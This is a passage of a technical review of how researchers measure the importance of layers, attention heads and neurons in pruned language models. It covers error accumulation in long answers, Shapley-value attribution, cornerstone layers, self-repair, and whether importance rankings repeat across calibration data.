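Without that kind of checking, long answers could make almost any layer look critical. Suppose that removing a layer gives every token an extra 0.1 percent chance of an error that ruins the answer. A one-token answer is almost unaffected, but the chance of such an error is 18 percent in a 200-token solution and 99 percent in a 5,000-token one. The layer would seem trivial on MMLU, fairly important on GSM8K and indispensable on competition problems, even if it had no special role in reasoning.

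Shrestha and colleagues give an example of how an early error carries forward. A pruned model has to work out how many eggs 32 chickens lay in a week if each lays 6 a day. It calculates 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192. It then multiplies 364 by 7 incorrectly, but the answer would have been wrong even if it had done this step correctly.

He and colleagues analyse the process mathematically. Before choosing a token, the model gives every possible token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If pruning changes the scores by amounts Δz, the distance between the old and new probabilities (the KL divergence) is roughly

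KL ≈ Var(Δz) / 2T²

T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. The variance gives more weight to likelier tokens. Raising every score by the same amount has no effect, so only uneven changes matter. In a long answer, this disturbance recurs at every token. Likelihood scoring avoids a second source of error, which arises when the pruned model writes a different token and its later predictions are then based on different text.

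To test this, they compared Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with a version missing eight attention parts. The two models' outputs were most alike at the first token and much less alike afterwards. Accumulating errors would produce this pattern, but two correct solutions worded differently would also diverge after the first few tokens.

Results on longer problems fit the same explanation. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that pruning Qwen3-8B using Block Influence reduced accuracy on MMLU gradually. Accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems whose solutions can run to thousands of tokens, collapsed after the loss of one layer and was near zero once a tenth of the layers were gone. Removing layers one at a time showed that almost every layer mattered on AIME24. The paper concludes that reasoning depends on contributions from across the network, but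 either accumulating errors or the greater difficulty of the problems would produce the same result.

Some of these failures are loops rather than mistakes in reasoning, and a one-token answer can't loop. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-word or 30-token sequence at least ten times. With Qwen3-8B intact, one in ten answers looped, compared with four in ten after they removed one layer and all of them after they removed two.

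But accumulation can't be the full explanation. With one layer missing, Qwen3-8B still did better as its thinking allowance rose from 512 to 8,192 tokens, which would be strange if each extra token only added risk. Thinking mode was also the more robust mode on GSM8K, even though it should produce longer answers.

Shrestha and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on short sums in two ways, before and after removing seven of its layers. When they checked only which digit the model gave the highest probability, pruning lowered accuracy from 96 to 37 percent. When the model wrote out an answer, accuracy fell from 80 to 22 percent. The gap between the two methods was 16 points before pruning and 15 points after, so nearly all the damage from pruning appeared even when errors had no chance to build up. However, the answers are short, so this is weak evidence about solutions that run to thousands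 of tokens.

The same group used a language model to classify 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the intact model and 100 from the pruned model after retraining. Answers with only logic errors made up 67 of the first sample and 66 of the second, while those with only arithmetic errors rose from 14 to 23. However, the intact model gets only about 11 percent of the problems wrong, and the pruned one about 71 percent. Per 100 problems attempted, logic-only errors therefore rose from about 7 to 47 and arithmetic-only errors from about 1.5 to 16. The group emphasises the rise in arithmetic errors, but removing seven layers evidently damaged more than calculation. Some of the logic errors could still stem from earlier mistakes, since a wrong step in the logic can follow from one.

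One way to separate a layer's role in reasoning from the effect of answer length is to use a task that needs no reasoning but has answers as long and as strictly marked as the mathematics. For example, the model could copy out a long list of numbers. If removing the layer harmed copying as much as it harmed GSM8K performance, there would be little reason to call it a reasoning layer. Another way is to give the model with the layer removed a correct partial solution and score only the next token, so that earlier errors can't affect the result.

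*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* has neither control. Its MMLU comparison uses the same questions throughout, but switching from likelihood to generation changes both how answers are marked and how long they are.

The distilled models in the study by Nepal and colleagues come closer, apparently by accident. They were prompted to think before answering on both TriviaQA and mathematics, with the same limit of 8,000 tokens, but removing a single layer did far less damage on TriviaQA than on mathematics. This is some evidence that length alone doesn't create the critical layers. However, the study doesn't report how long the trivia answers were, and the lenient marking of TriviaQA could hide many errors that a copying test would reveal.

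## Scoring layers in combination with Shapley values

Most of the experiments so far, however they mark the answers, remove one layer and keep all the others. This can make an important layer look unimportant if another layer does the same job. Suppose a model scores 80 percent on a test with layers A and B, 80 percent with only one of them, and 20 percent with neither. Removing either layer alone doesn't change the test score, so both get an importance score of 0, but removing both lowers the test score by 60 percentage points.

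The Shapley value avoids this problem by testing a layer in every possible combination with the others. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. In the example, start with neither layer and add them back one at a time. There are two possible orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 60 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 60 |
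| Average | 30 | 30 |

Each layer gets 30, and the two values add up to the 60 points that the pair is worth.

For a model with n layers, write v(S) for its score when only the layers in the set S are present. The Shapley value of layer i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of layers that leaves out layer i, and |S| is the number of layers in S. The first bracket is a weight, which *Compositional RL* (2026) explains as the fraction of all n! orderings of the layers in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two layers, both weights are one half. The second bracket is what layer i adds to S.

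Layers need to be scored in combination because their effects don't simply add up. Changing one layer changes the hidden states that later layers receive, and those layers may amplify the change or compensate for it. If the effects did add up, a layer would contribute the same amount to every combination, and its Shapley value would equal the loss from removing it alone, as *All for 1-Bit* (2026) points out.

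Exact Shapley values require testing every combination of layers, and a 32-layer model has 2³², or about 4.3 billion. In *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026), Ding, Tong and colleagues needed 15 minutes to test 8,000 combinations on one processor, measuring only perplexity on ten short passages. At that rate, testing all 4.3 billion would take 15 years. If each altered model instead needed ten minutes to write its GSM8K solutions, the total would be about 80,000 years. Exact values are feasible only for models with few layers, such as those in *TACTICL* (2026), which work with tables of data.

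### What the values settle

The Shapley value is the only way to divide the credit that has four properties, according to *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025):

- The shares add up to the total.
- Layers that contribute equally to every combination get equal shares.
- A layer that never changes the score gets zero.
- If two tests are added together, each layer's shares add together too.

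So if everyone accepts these properties, choosing a test and defining what it means to remove a layer determines how the credit is shared among the layers.

The shares don't show how the layers work together. Suppose the model above needs both layers, so it gets 80 percent with both and 20 percent with one or neither. Whichever layer is added second now adds all 60 points, and each layer again averages 30. Layers that can replace each other and layers that are useless without each other get the same Shapley values. Single removal distinguishes them, since it gives each layer 0 in the first case and 60 in the second. Reporting both scores is therefore useful.

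The second case also shows that a layer can get a large share of the credit on a reasoning test without having a role in reasoning. One of the two layers might do the arithmetic while the other only keeps the text readable, and each would get 30. A control task is therefore still necessary, and researchers still have to choose one. The fourth property makes the comparison simple, because a layer's share on GSM8K minus its share on the control task is its share of the difference between the two scores.

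Shapley values also don't come with a threshold for calling a layer critical. Dividing 60 points equally among 32 layers gives each about 1.9, but the theory doesn't determine whether a layer with 4 points is critical, or one with 10.

Even exact Shapley values depend on the intervention. In *TACTICL*, layer 0 was by far the most harmful layer to delete. When the study replaced layers instead, layers 0 to 2 seemed safe to change, and layer 11 seemed to be the one to avoid changing.

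### Cornerstone layers

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues estimated Shapley values for the language models LLaMA3-8B, LLaMA3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. They scored the attention part and the MLP of each layer separately, which gives 64 parts in LLaMA3-8B and 160 in LLaMA3-70B. Their six tests were BoolQ, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, PIQA, Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and OpenBookQA (elementary science).

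To make the calculation manageable, the researchers removed at most four parts at a time, and only neighbouring ones. They reasoned that a model missing many parts performs no better than chance, so restoring one changes nothing, and they expected distant parts to interact less. By their formula, the calculation for LLaMA3-8B then requires about 250 altered models instead of 2⁶⁴.

In each model, a few parts near the start had far higher values than the rest. Zhang and colleagues call them cornerstone layers. The table numbers layers from 0, and its last two columns give the average drop in accuracy from removing a single part.

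| Model | Cornerstones | Top three parts' share of the credit | Drop, cornerstone | Drop, other part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | Attention 0, MLP 0, MLP 1 | 29.1% | 29.3% | 1.6% |
| LLaMA3-70B | Attention 0, MLP 0, MLP 3 | 37.0% | 36.7% | 0.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Attention 0, MLP 0, MLP 1 | 37.5% | 23.5% | 1.3% |

For Mixtral, the study gives layer 3 in its text but layer 1 in its table. If the credit were split equally among all parts, three of them would together get 4.7 percent in LLaMA3-8B and 1.9 percent in LLaMA3-70B.

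The top of the Shapley ranking agrees well with the results of removing one part at a time. Removing one cornerstone usually reduced the Llama models to chance accuracy, while removing any other part typically had little effect. Mixtral was less affected and stayed above chance on five of the six tests. But Zhang and colleagues don't report a rank correlation between the two scores, so it's unclear whether the two scores agree about the other 61 or 157 parts. Some agreement is also expected because the single removals are among the samples used to estimate the Shapley values.

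The shortcuts undermine the main reason for using Shapley values. Four neighbouring parts make up at most two whole layers, so the sampling never removes layers 10 and 20 together. If those layers can replace each other, both look unimportant, just as they do when layers are removed one at a time. The argument about guessing is also doubtful when so little is removed, since Llama 2 70B lost far more than two layers in Gromov and colleagues' tests before its MMLU accuracy collapsed. Zhang and colleagues say that stopping at four parts inflates the values but keeps their order accurate. They don't demonstrate this, and they list possible bias from the sampling as a limitation. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) also simplifies the problem, using a sliding window to concentrate on nearby layers.

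All six tests use multiple-choice or yes/no questions, and the first few layers also stood out on MMLU in this format. Credit might have been divided more evenly among the layers if the tests had required written answers.

Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that the cornerstone layers process the initial input and produce the output that every later layer builds on, and that the other layers work together and may overlap in function. The second hypothesis would explain why removing one of these other layers has so little effect, but testing it requires removing larger and more scattered combinations of layers than they tried.

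*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) did use GSM8K and found high values elsewhere. It estimated Shapley values for the attention heads of TinyLlama, a 22-layer model, from how pairs of heads interact on 500 problems. The highest-scoring heads were mostly in layers 8 to 16, and many heads in the early and late layers scored low. This doesn't contradict the cornerstone result, because two of the three cornerstones in each model are MLPs, which a study of heads leaves out, and an attention part can be essential even if the model can do without any one of its heads.

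### Pruning as a cooperative game

Ding and colleagues estimate Shapley values for whole layers and test far more varied combinations. They start from an example in which the two layers that are cheapest to remove individually are not the cheapest pair:

| Removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Layer 27 | 14.98 |
| Layer 10 | 14.99 |
| Layer 11 | 15.02 |
| Layers 27 and 10 | 15.45 |
| Layers 10 and 11 | 15.43 |

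Re-scoring the layers after the first deletion doesn't help, because it removes layer 27 first and then layer 10. The example illustrates the problem, although a perplexity difference of 0.03 doesn't matter in practice.

Their method has two stages. For a 32-layer model, they first create 8,000 pruned versions that each keep a random set of 30, 27, 24, 21 or 18 layers. Each version's score is the intact model's perplexity divided by its own, so a score near 1 means pruning barely changed the perplexity. They measure perplexity on ten BookCorpus samples of up to 128 tokens.

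In the second stage they train a surrogate, a very small network that predicts the score from a list of 32 ones and zeros showing which layers are present. To measure layer 11's contribution to a particular combination, they run the surrogate with layer 11 set to 1 and again with it set to 0, and take the difference between the two predictions. They average these differences over many of the 80,000 combinations they sample, and prune the layers with the lowest averages. The whole process takes about half an hour. Testing the same combinations on the real model would take 160 or 320 hours (the paper gives both figures).

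The averages leave out combinations with few layers, so the result is not exactly a Shapley value. Leaving them out is sensible for pruning, because a three-layer version of a 32-layer model would not be useful, but it means the layers' shares may not add up to the total.

On new combinations of the same sizes, the surrogate accounts for about 94 percent of the variation in scores. Much of this could come from counting the layers, since a model with 18 layers will nearly always do worse than one with 30. The figure doesn't directly measure how well the surrogate estimates the much smaller effect of each layer, which it has to get right to rank them. When most of the test combinations had 16 or fewer layers, the figure fell to 25 percent.

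Ding and colleagues compare their method with four others. ShortGPT uses cosine similarity, Shortened-LLaMA uses the perplexity after removing each layer, SLEB re-scores the layers after each deletion, and SliceGPT shrinks the hidden state instead of deleting layers. Their method usually gives the lowest perplexity when many layers are removed. With nine layers removed from LLaMA-3-8B, it had a perplexity of 45 on Wikipedia text, compared with 64 for SLEB and 2,550 for ShortGPT.

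They also report nine tests that they label zero-shot reasoning. The label is broad, since one of the tests is LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Each cell in the table below gives the accuracy (in percent) of their method on Llama 2 7B, followed by that of the best rival. WSC273 is another test of what pronouns refer to.

| Layers removed | Average of nine tests | ARC-Challenge | WSC273 | LAMBADA |
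|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57.8 / 58.2 | 41.0 / 43.6 | 79.1 / 82.8 | 66.8 / 63.0 |
| 6 | 52.3 / 51.4 | 37.3 / 39.5 | 75.5 / 76.9 | 47.4 / 47.5 |
| 9 | 46.9 / 45.4 | 34.0 / 32.8 | 70.3 / 72.5 | 34.3 / 31.3 |
| 12 | 39.5 / 39.1 | 28.8 / 30.6 | 61.2 / 69.2 | 17.3 / 15.3 |

The method has the best average at three of the four sizes, by small margins. Ding and colleagues conclude that it preserves the layers critical for reasoning, and say that the other methods decline more sharply on "reasoning-focused tasks such as ARC-challenge and WSC273". Their results don't support this. In the table, the method comes first on ARC-Challenge once and never on WSC273. Including their results for LLaMA-3-8B and Llama 2 13B, it has the best ARC-Challenge score in 1 of 12 comparisons and the best LAMBADA score in 9. This would be expected from choosing layers by perplexity, since LAMBADA tests word prediction.

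The evidence from ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult questions about whether one statement follows from another, is no stronger. The method ranks first in two of the three rounds, but its accuracy in those rounds is 36.7 and 36.6 percent, and random guessing among the three possible answers would get about 33 percent.

### Losses that don't add up

*One-for-All Pruning* (2025) reports, citing earlier work on a method called EvoPress, that keeping layers with a higher total importance doesn't always give a better pruned model. This suggests that a layer's contribution isn't fixed, so adding up layers' separate scores won't reliably predict the effect of removing several of them.

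Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, provide a clear example on GSM8K. They didn't remove layers. A weight matrix can be broken down into separate directions of different strengths, and they deleted the strongest 1 percent in selected matrices of Llama-3.1-8B. They edited layers 16 to 24 first one at a time and then all together:

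| Layer edited | Points lost |
|---|---|
| 16 | 8.3 |
| 17 | 4.9 |
| 18 | 14.7 |
| 19 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 21.2 |
| 21 | 7.6 |
| 22 | 18.9 |
| 23 | 5.7 |
| 24 | 11.4 |
| All nine together | 34.3 |

The nine separate losses add up to 99.5 points, which is more than the model's original score of 57.8 percent. Some overlap is inevitable, because each correct answer can be lost only once. But if each edit had independently spoiled its share of the remaining correct answers, the joint loss would have been about 50 points. The actual loss of 34.3 points means that the edits tend to spoil the same problems, or that later edits do less harm once earlier ones have disrupted the computation.

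Shihab and colleagues call this partial redundancy, but it's the opposite of the redundancy between layers A and B. When layers can replace each other, the joint loss is larger than the sum of the separate losses. Here the joint loss is much smaller than the sum, as expected if the layers depended on one another. Joint losses larger than the sum also occur in language models, for example in Su and colleagues' tests on nearby groups of layers.

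Accuracy gains from removing layers don't reliably add up either. In *Do All Individual Layers Help?*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for layers in vision-language models whose removal improves accuracy on a particular task. They zeroed only the attention part of each layer, because zeroing the MLP in an early layer or the last layer made accuracy collapse. After finding the best layer to zero in LLaVA-Next, they tried zeroing each remaining layer along with it.

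In two of the six categories of a test called MMStar, they found no suitable second layer. In the other four, zeroing both layers gave lower accuracy than zeroing the first alone. For mathematics, accuracy fell from 31.0 to 25.7 percent. (The single-layer figures here come from the study's comparison of different ways to alter a layer, because the table that sets one layer against two seems to have some of them in the wrong columns. The main results give 32.9 percent for mathematics with one layer zeroed.)

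Liu and colleagues infer that few layers interfere with any one task and that dependencies between layers may obscure what each one does. Their experiment is weak evidence for either claim, because they started with only ten sample questions when choosing the layers, and removing a second layer could easily have seemed to help on those by chance. The search also fixes the first layer before looking for the second, so it can't find a pair where removing both layers helps but removing either alone doesn't. Ding and colleagues demonstrated the same weakness in step-by-step pruning.

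### Self-repair

Losses don't add up partly because later parts of a model can behave differently once an earlier one is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that ablating one attention layer in a model recalling facts caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would be an obvious explanation for such backups.

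*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for single attention heads by comparing how much a head's output directly adds to the score of the correct next token with how far that score falls when the head is ablated. If a head adds 2 but the score falls by only 0.5, the rest of the model has made up 1.5. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was imperfect.

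Self-repair can hide the components that provide it, as with layers A and B. This also happens in a real model, GPT-2 small, where earlier researchers had identified three main heads that copy a person's name into the answer and eight that act as backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well ablation could distinguish the backups from the model's other heads, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ablating heads one at a time in the intact model scored 0.60. Removing the three main heads first, then measuring how much more each remaining head mattered, scored 0.94.

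However, "backup" may be the wrong description. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that nothing switches on after an ablation. Suppose one component adds 10 to the score of the right answer, and a later one always subtracts 30% of what it receives. The intact model's score is 10 − 3 = 7. Removing the first component lowers the score to 0, a drop of 7 instead of 10. The difference of 3 looks like a repair, but the later component is still following the same rule, and subtracts 0 because it receives 0.

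They tested this on four models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried about half of the signal. Ahmad and colleagues varied that signal in steps, from its normal value (λ = 1) through none (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite answer (λ = −1), and measured the contribution of later components. Their proposed rule is

contribution = own + γλ

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal and γ is fixed. A backup that switched on would stay flat and then jump, while a component that follows this rule gives a straight line. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope. In 52 of these it was negative, meaning that the component opposed the signal, and Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights. Lines fitted to three signal levels also predicted the levels in between fairly well.

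This is good evidence for counterweights, but other routes may matter too. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from a small model, Pythia-410M, one after another. Heads that had been suppressing the answer almost stopped doing so, which fits the idea of a counterweight. But when the study cut only the direct connections from the removed heads to selected backup heads, the backups didn't respond as they had to full removal, so their response must depend at least partly on indirect changes.

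Counterweights could also explain some cases in which removing a layer improves a score. In the example above, removing the later component raises the score from 7 to 10. The later component has a Shapley value of −1.5, and the first has a value of 8.5. The negative value is correct for this test, but the later component might be useful on other tasks, for instance by holding back answers that the model would otherwise give too readily.

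There is less evidence about whole layers. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped layers in models for tabular data and found that predictions often got worse immediately but recovered in later layers. In one of the models, TabPFN(2.5), they typically did not recover after changes to early layers. This resembles how a language model collapses when it loses a cornerstone layer, though the models are very different. Ahmad and colleagues measured a single answer token and leave open whether their rule applies when a model generates text, which would include long written solutions like those on GSM8K.

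## Testing whether importance scores are repeatable and specific to reasoning

Mishra tested whether researchers can measure a component's importance for reasoning reliably enough to act on it. Mishra scored attention heads and MLP neurons instead of whole layers, so any conclusion about layer rankings is an inference from these results.

### Four models and three scoring targets

Two of the four models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and its 7B counterpart, learned to reason by distillation from a larger DeepSeek model. The other two, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, are chat models from the same family that did not have that training. The 1.5B models have 336 heads each, and the 7B models have 784 each.

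Each head's score is the rise in loss on the scoring target after mean ablation:

score = L(target, head ablated) − L(target, intact model)

L is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to each correct token. It is 0 if the model is certain of every token, and 0.69 if it gives each one 50 percent. The calibration examples included the working (chain of thought) that the model had written for each problem. Mishra compared three targets:

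| Target | Tokens scored | What comes before them |
|---|---|---|
| Answer after working | The final answer | The problem and the working |
| Working | The working | The problem |
| Answer without working | The final answer | The problem |

The paper's setup section describes the working target, like the other two, as "final-answer tokens". This must be a slip, because the abstract, the pruning results and the recommendations all describe it as scoring the reasoning tokens.

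### Why the final answer is a poor target

If the working ends with "so the shop takes in 66 dollars", the model only has to copy the 66 to give its final answer. With the working included, the loss on the answer was between 0.00009 and 0.0036 across the four models, a typical probability of at least 99.6 percent for each correct token. Without the working, that probability was between 19 and 29 percent.

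When a model predicts a target almost perfectly, that target gives very little information about the model's heads. In each distilled model, a single head had about 97 percent or more of the total importance, and the order of the rest was close to arbitrary. The rank correlation between this ranking and the ranking computed from the working was 0.12 to 0.35.

Mishra then removed the lowest-scoring heads, up to the number at which a model pruned by the working target kept about half of its GSM8K accuracy. The table shows how much more accuracy each model lost when Mishra used the answer after working, instead of the working, to choose which heads to remove.

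| Model | Heads removed | Extra loss (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 1.5B | 40 | 27.6 | 18.8 to 37.3 |
| Chat, 1.5B | 44 | 32.2 | 26.4 to 38.6 |
| Distilled, 7B | 118 | −1.1 | −18.6 to 21.2 |
| Chat, 7B | 118 | 20.5 | −7.4 to 38.4 |

The 1.5B result is strong because Mishra repeated the whole procedure with five different calibration samples, and the working target won every time in both models. The 7B results, from three samples each, are unresolved. In the distilled model, the gap changed sign between samples (−7.2, 22.8 and −18.8 points).

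The limit of 1,024 tokens per answer may also have affected the distilled models' results. The distilled 7B model solved 71 percent of the GSM8K problems in this test. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Accurately Pruned via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, gave the same model 32,000 tokens, and it solved 94 percent of the problems in MATH500, a harder benchmark. They also found that heavy pruning makes such models write much longer answers. Mishra's pruned models may therefore have lost some of their accuracy because their answers were cut off at the token limit.

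Copying can't fully explain why the final answer is a poor target. The answer without working leaves nothing to copy, but using it to choose which heads to prune lowered accuracy by 27.6 points in the distilled 1.5B model and 35.9 in the chat model, at least as much as using the answer after working. A likelier reason is that the accuracy test requires a model to write out its working, and only the working target measures that. When the target was the answer after working, only 56 to 64 percent of the outputs had a readable final answer, compared with over 97 percent for the working target.

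The working also contains many more tokens than the answer, so its scores average over more data. Mishra didn't compare targets with equal numbers of tokens. Lucas and colleagues held the amount of text constant, although they used a different method and removed individual weights. When they removed half of the weights from the distilled 7B model, its accuracy on MATH500 was 74 percent with calibration on web text, 81 percent with mathematics problems alone, and 90 percent with the problems and the model's own working. This supports scoring the working at the 7B size, where Mishra's results are unclear.

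Among the layer studies, Nepal and colleagues avoid this problem because they had models write full solutions. The problem is more likely to affect Hinostroza and colleagues' results on MathInstruct, because they measured the last token of a worked example. If the solution has already stated the answer by then, removing a layer mostly tests whether the model can still copy it.

### A prediction that failed

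Before running the pruning tests, Mishra registered a prediction that the models with the most concentrated scores would lose the most accuracy, because if one head holds nearly all the importance, pruning will protect that head and choose among the others almost at random. The tests showed the opposite trend, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between concentration and extra loss. But with only four models, a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in three.

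In Mishra's four models, concentration was higher in the two distilled models than in the two chat models. The top head's share was 97 percent in the distilled 1.5B model and over 99 percent in the distilled 7B one, but 26 and 60 percent in the chat models. Mishra leaves the question open, saying that concentration can't be separated from size because "both high-concentration models are the 7B ones", but the figure for the distilled 1.5B model contradicts that.

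### When accuracy and perplexity disagree

Mishra recommends judging a pruned model by its accuracy, arguing that perplexity can miss the damage. The study's evidence for this is weak. Mishra writes in the abstract that perplexity "barely moves", but in the distilled 1.5B model the bad target raised the loss on the working by 3.18 more than the good target did, making perplexity 24 times as high. Accuracy and perplexity favour different targets in the 7B chat model, but its accuracy gap might be zero. In the distilled 7B model, both measures slightly favour the answer target.

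Other studies provide better evidence. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) masked each attention head in turn, measured the rise in loss, and used these scores to decide which weights to remove. They compared this with Wanda, a standard method based on the sizes of weights and their inputs. With 20 percent of its weights removed, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.8 percent on ARC-Challenge using their method and 43.9 percent using Wanda, though Wanda gave better perplexity (8.7 against 9.6).

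Accuracy can be erratic too. On GSM8K, a model pruned with Wanda scored 59.5 percent with 10 percent of its weights removed and 72.1 percent with 20 percent removed, an increase that is hard to explain as damage from pruning.

Perplexity and accuracy can diverge because accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends only on which option the model rates most likely. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) uses this to explain why their correlation in compressed models ranges from 0.77 on HellaSwag to 0.20 on BoolQ. If pruning halves the probability of all four options, the loss on the right option rises by 0.69 and accuracy stays the same. If pruning lowers the right option's probability from 26 to 24 percent while a wrong option stays at 25, the loss rises by only 0.08, but the model now chooses the wrong answer.

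The choice of measure can change an importance ranking completely. In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) fine-tuned small Pythia models on one subject at a time, then copied the output of one head or MLP at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and scored each component by how much of the improvement this restored. On MMLU, the rankings by loss and by accuracy were unrelated, with correlations of −0.07, −0.17 and 0.00 in three training runs. The fine-tuned model had learned to stop after giving its answer, and about 89 percent of the improvement in loss came from the end-of-text token, so a component could rank near the top by loss because it helped the model stop.

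### Do the rankings repeat?

Mishra checked repeatability by splitting the calibration set in two, scoring the components on each half, and calculating the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. With n components and no ties, this is

r = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a component's two ranks. If two halves rank four layers the same way except that the top two change places, Σd² is 2 and r is 0.8.

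The table combines Mishra's results for neurons in the distilled 1.5B model with Asiaee's for heads and whole MLPs.

| Components | What differs between the rankings | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | Half of the calibration set | 0.059 |
| Groups of 30 neurons | Half of the calibration set | 0.367 |
| Groups of 100 neurons | Half of the calibration set | 0.781 |
| Heads and MLPs | Half of the calibration set | 0.978 |
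| Heads and MLPs | Wording of the prompt | 0.71 to 0.99 |
| Heads and MLPs | Training run and calibration set | 0.44 to 0.96 |

A ranking of single neurons is therefore mostly noise. Removing one typically changed the loss by 0.000024, about a quarter of the change that rounding errors alone can cause. (The model has about 250,000 neurons.)

Mishra also argues that the effects of single neurons cancel out, because their sum usually had the opposite sign from the effect of removing the whole group. The sum was negative in all 50 groups, which implies that removing the neurons should help. Interactions between neurons could cause this, but so could a small, consistent measurement error. An error of −0.00002 per neuron would add up to −0.002 over 100 neurons and could make every total negative. The finding that single-neuron scores don't repeat is therefore better supported than Mishra's explanation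 for it.

Layers are far larger than these groups, since one layer of the same model has 8,960 neurons as well as its attention heads. So a layer ranking should repeat well if its scores come from the loss on enough text. *FastJEV* (2026) provides some direct evidence from three models that answer questions about images. It chose six layers to prune from each model, using between 8 and 128 questions from each of three separate samples, and got the same six layers for each model every time.

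A repeatable score can still be uninformative. *Entropy-Based Block Pruning for Efficient Large Language Models* (2025) measured how much each layer changes the entropy of the hidden state and found that the layers' relative importance was much the same on web text, Wikipedia, medical text and legal text. Such a score may be stable because, like cosine similarity, it hardly responds to the task.

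### Subtracting a baseline

Mishra scored each head on reasoning and on matched text without reasoning, then subtracted the second score from the first to isolate importance for reasoning. If some heads specialise in reasoning, ranking them by this difference should give a clearly different order from ranking them by raw importance.

Mishra compared the top 5, 10 and 20 percent of heads in the raw and "reasoning-specific" rankings. The two rankings differed about as much as the reasoning-specific ranking differed from itself when recomputed on other data, with ratios of 1.00, 1.08 and 0.97. A stricter control, which used a shuffled version of the model's own working, brought the two rankings closer together, with a correlation of 0.51. Mishra concludes that the reasoning-specific components are largely the generally important ones.

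There is another possible explanation, which psychologists know from comparing people's scores on two similar tests. Subtraction removes what the two scores share and keeps the errors of both. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* gives a formula for the repeatability of a difference:

r(difference) = (r₁ + r₂ − 2c) / (2 − 2c)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the repeatabilities of the two scores, and c is the correlation between them. The formula assumes both scores are equally spread out. If each score has a repeatability of 0.9 and they correlate at 0.8, the difference has a repeatability of only 0.5. *The reliability paradox* makes the same point about psychological tests in which researchers subtract a baseline because they expect it to correlate highly with the main score.

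Mishra's result could mean that no heads specialise in reasoning, or that the difference was too noisy to reveal them. A larger calibration set would help to tell which. If the specific ranking became repeatable and still matched the raw one, Mishra's conclusion would be much stronger.

Mishra ran a more direct test on neurons, ablating either the top "reasoning-specific" group or the group with the highest raw importance:

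| Share of neurons ablated | Rise in loss, specific group | Rise in loss, raw group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.98 | 1.31 |
| 10% | 1.47 | 1.68 |

The specific group did less damage to reasoning than the raw group every time, and Mishra infers that protecting the specific group during pruning would work less well. That is useful advice for pruning, but it isn't evidence against specialised neurons, because the raw group contains the neurons with the largest estimated effect on reasoning and should do the most damage whether or not specialised neurons exist.

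The study did not measure the damage to other text. Suppose ablating 1 percent of the neurons raised the loss on ordinary prose by 0.02 for the specific group and by 0.60 for the raw group. The specific group would then be a good candidate for a set of reasoning neurons, even though it matters less for reasoning than the raw group does. Its actual effect on reasoning is well above that of random groups, which raised the loss by at most 0.085. The test also relies on loss, although Mishra recommends accuracy. In addition, the method for scoring neurons had failed one of the study's checks against real ablation.

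### Specific neurons, general-purpose layers

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured damage to other tasks directly. For each of six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, they found the components that ranked in the top tenth for at least half of the examples. They call this set the task's circuit. They then ablated each circuit and tested the model on every task:

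specificity gap = accuracy lost when ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost when ablating the other tasks' circuits

A gap near zero means that a task's own circuit matters no more to it than any other circuit. Each cell below gives results for two scoring methods. The middle column gives the median share of an example's top components that belong to the task's circuit.

| Components | Shared across examples | Specificity gap (points) |
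|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% / 78.4% | 0.7 / 5.4 |
| Neurons | 3.9% / 4.5% | 29.4 / 26.8 |

Heads and MLPs were consistent, but only neurons were specific, and those varied from one example to the next. The neurons' specificity goes against Mishra's claim that specific importance can't be separated from general importance. However, the tasks needed only a single answer token, and the models had at most 4 billion parameters.

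The choice of scoring method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. Overlap is the number of components two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Circuits that two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 for heads and MLPs. Circuits that one of those methods found for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

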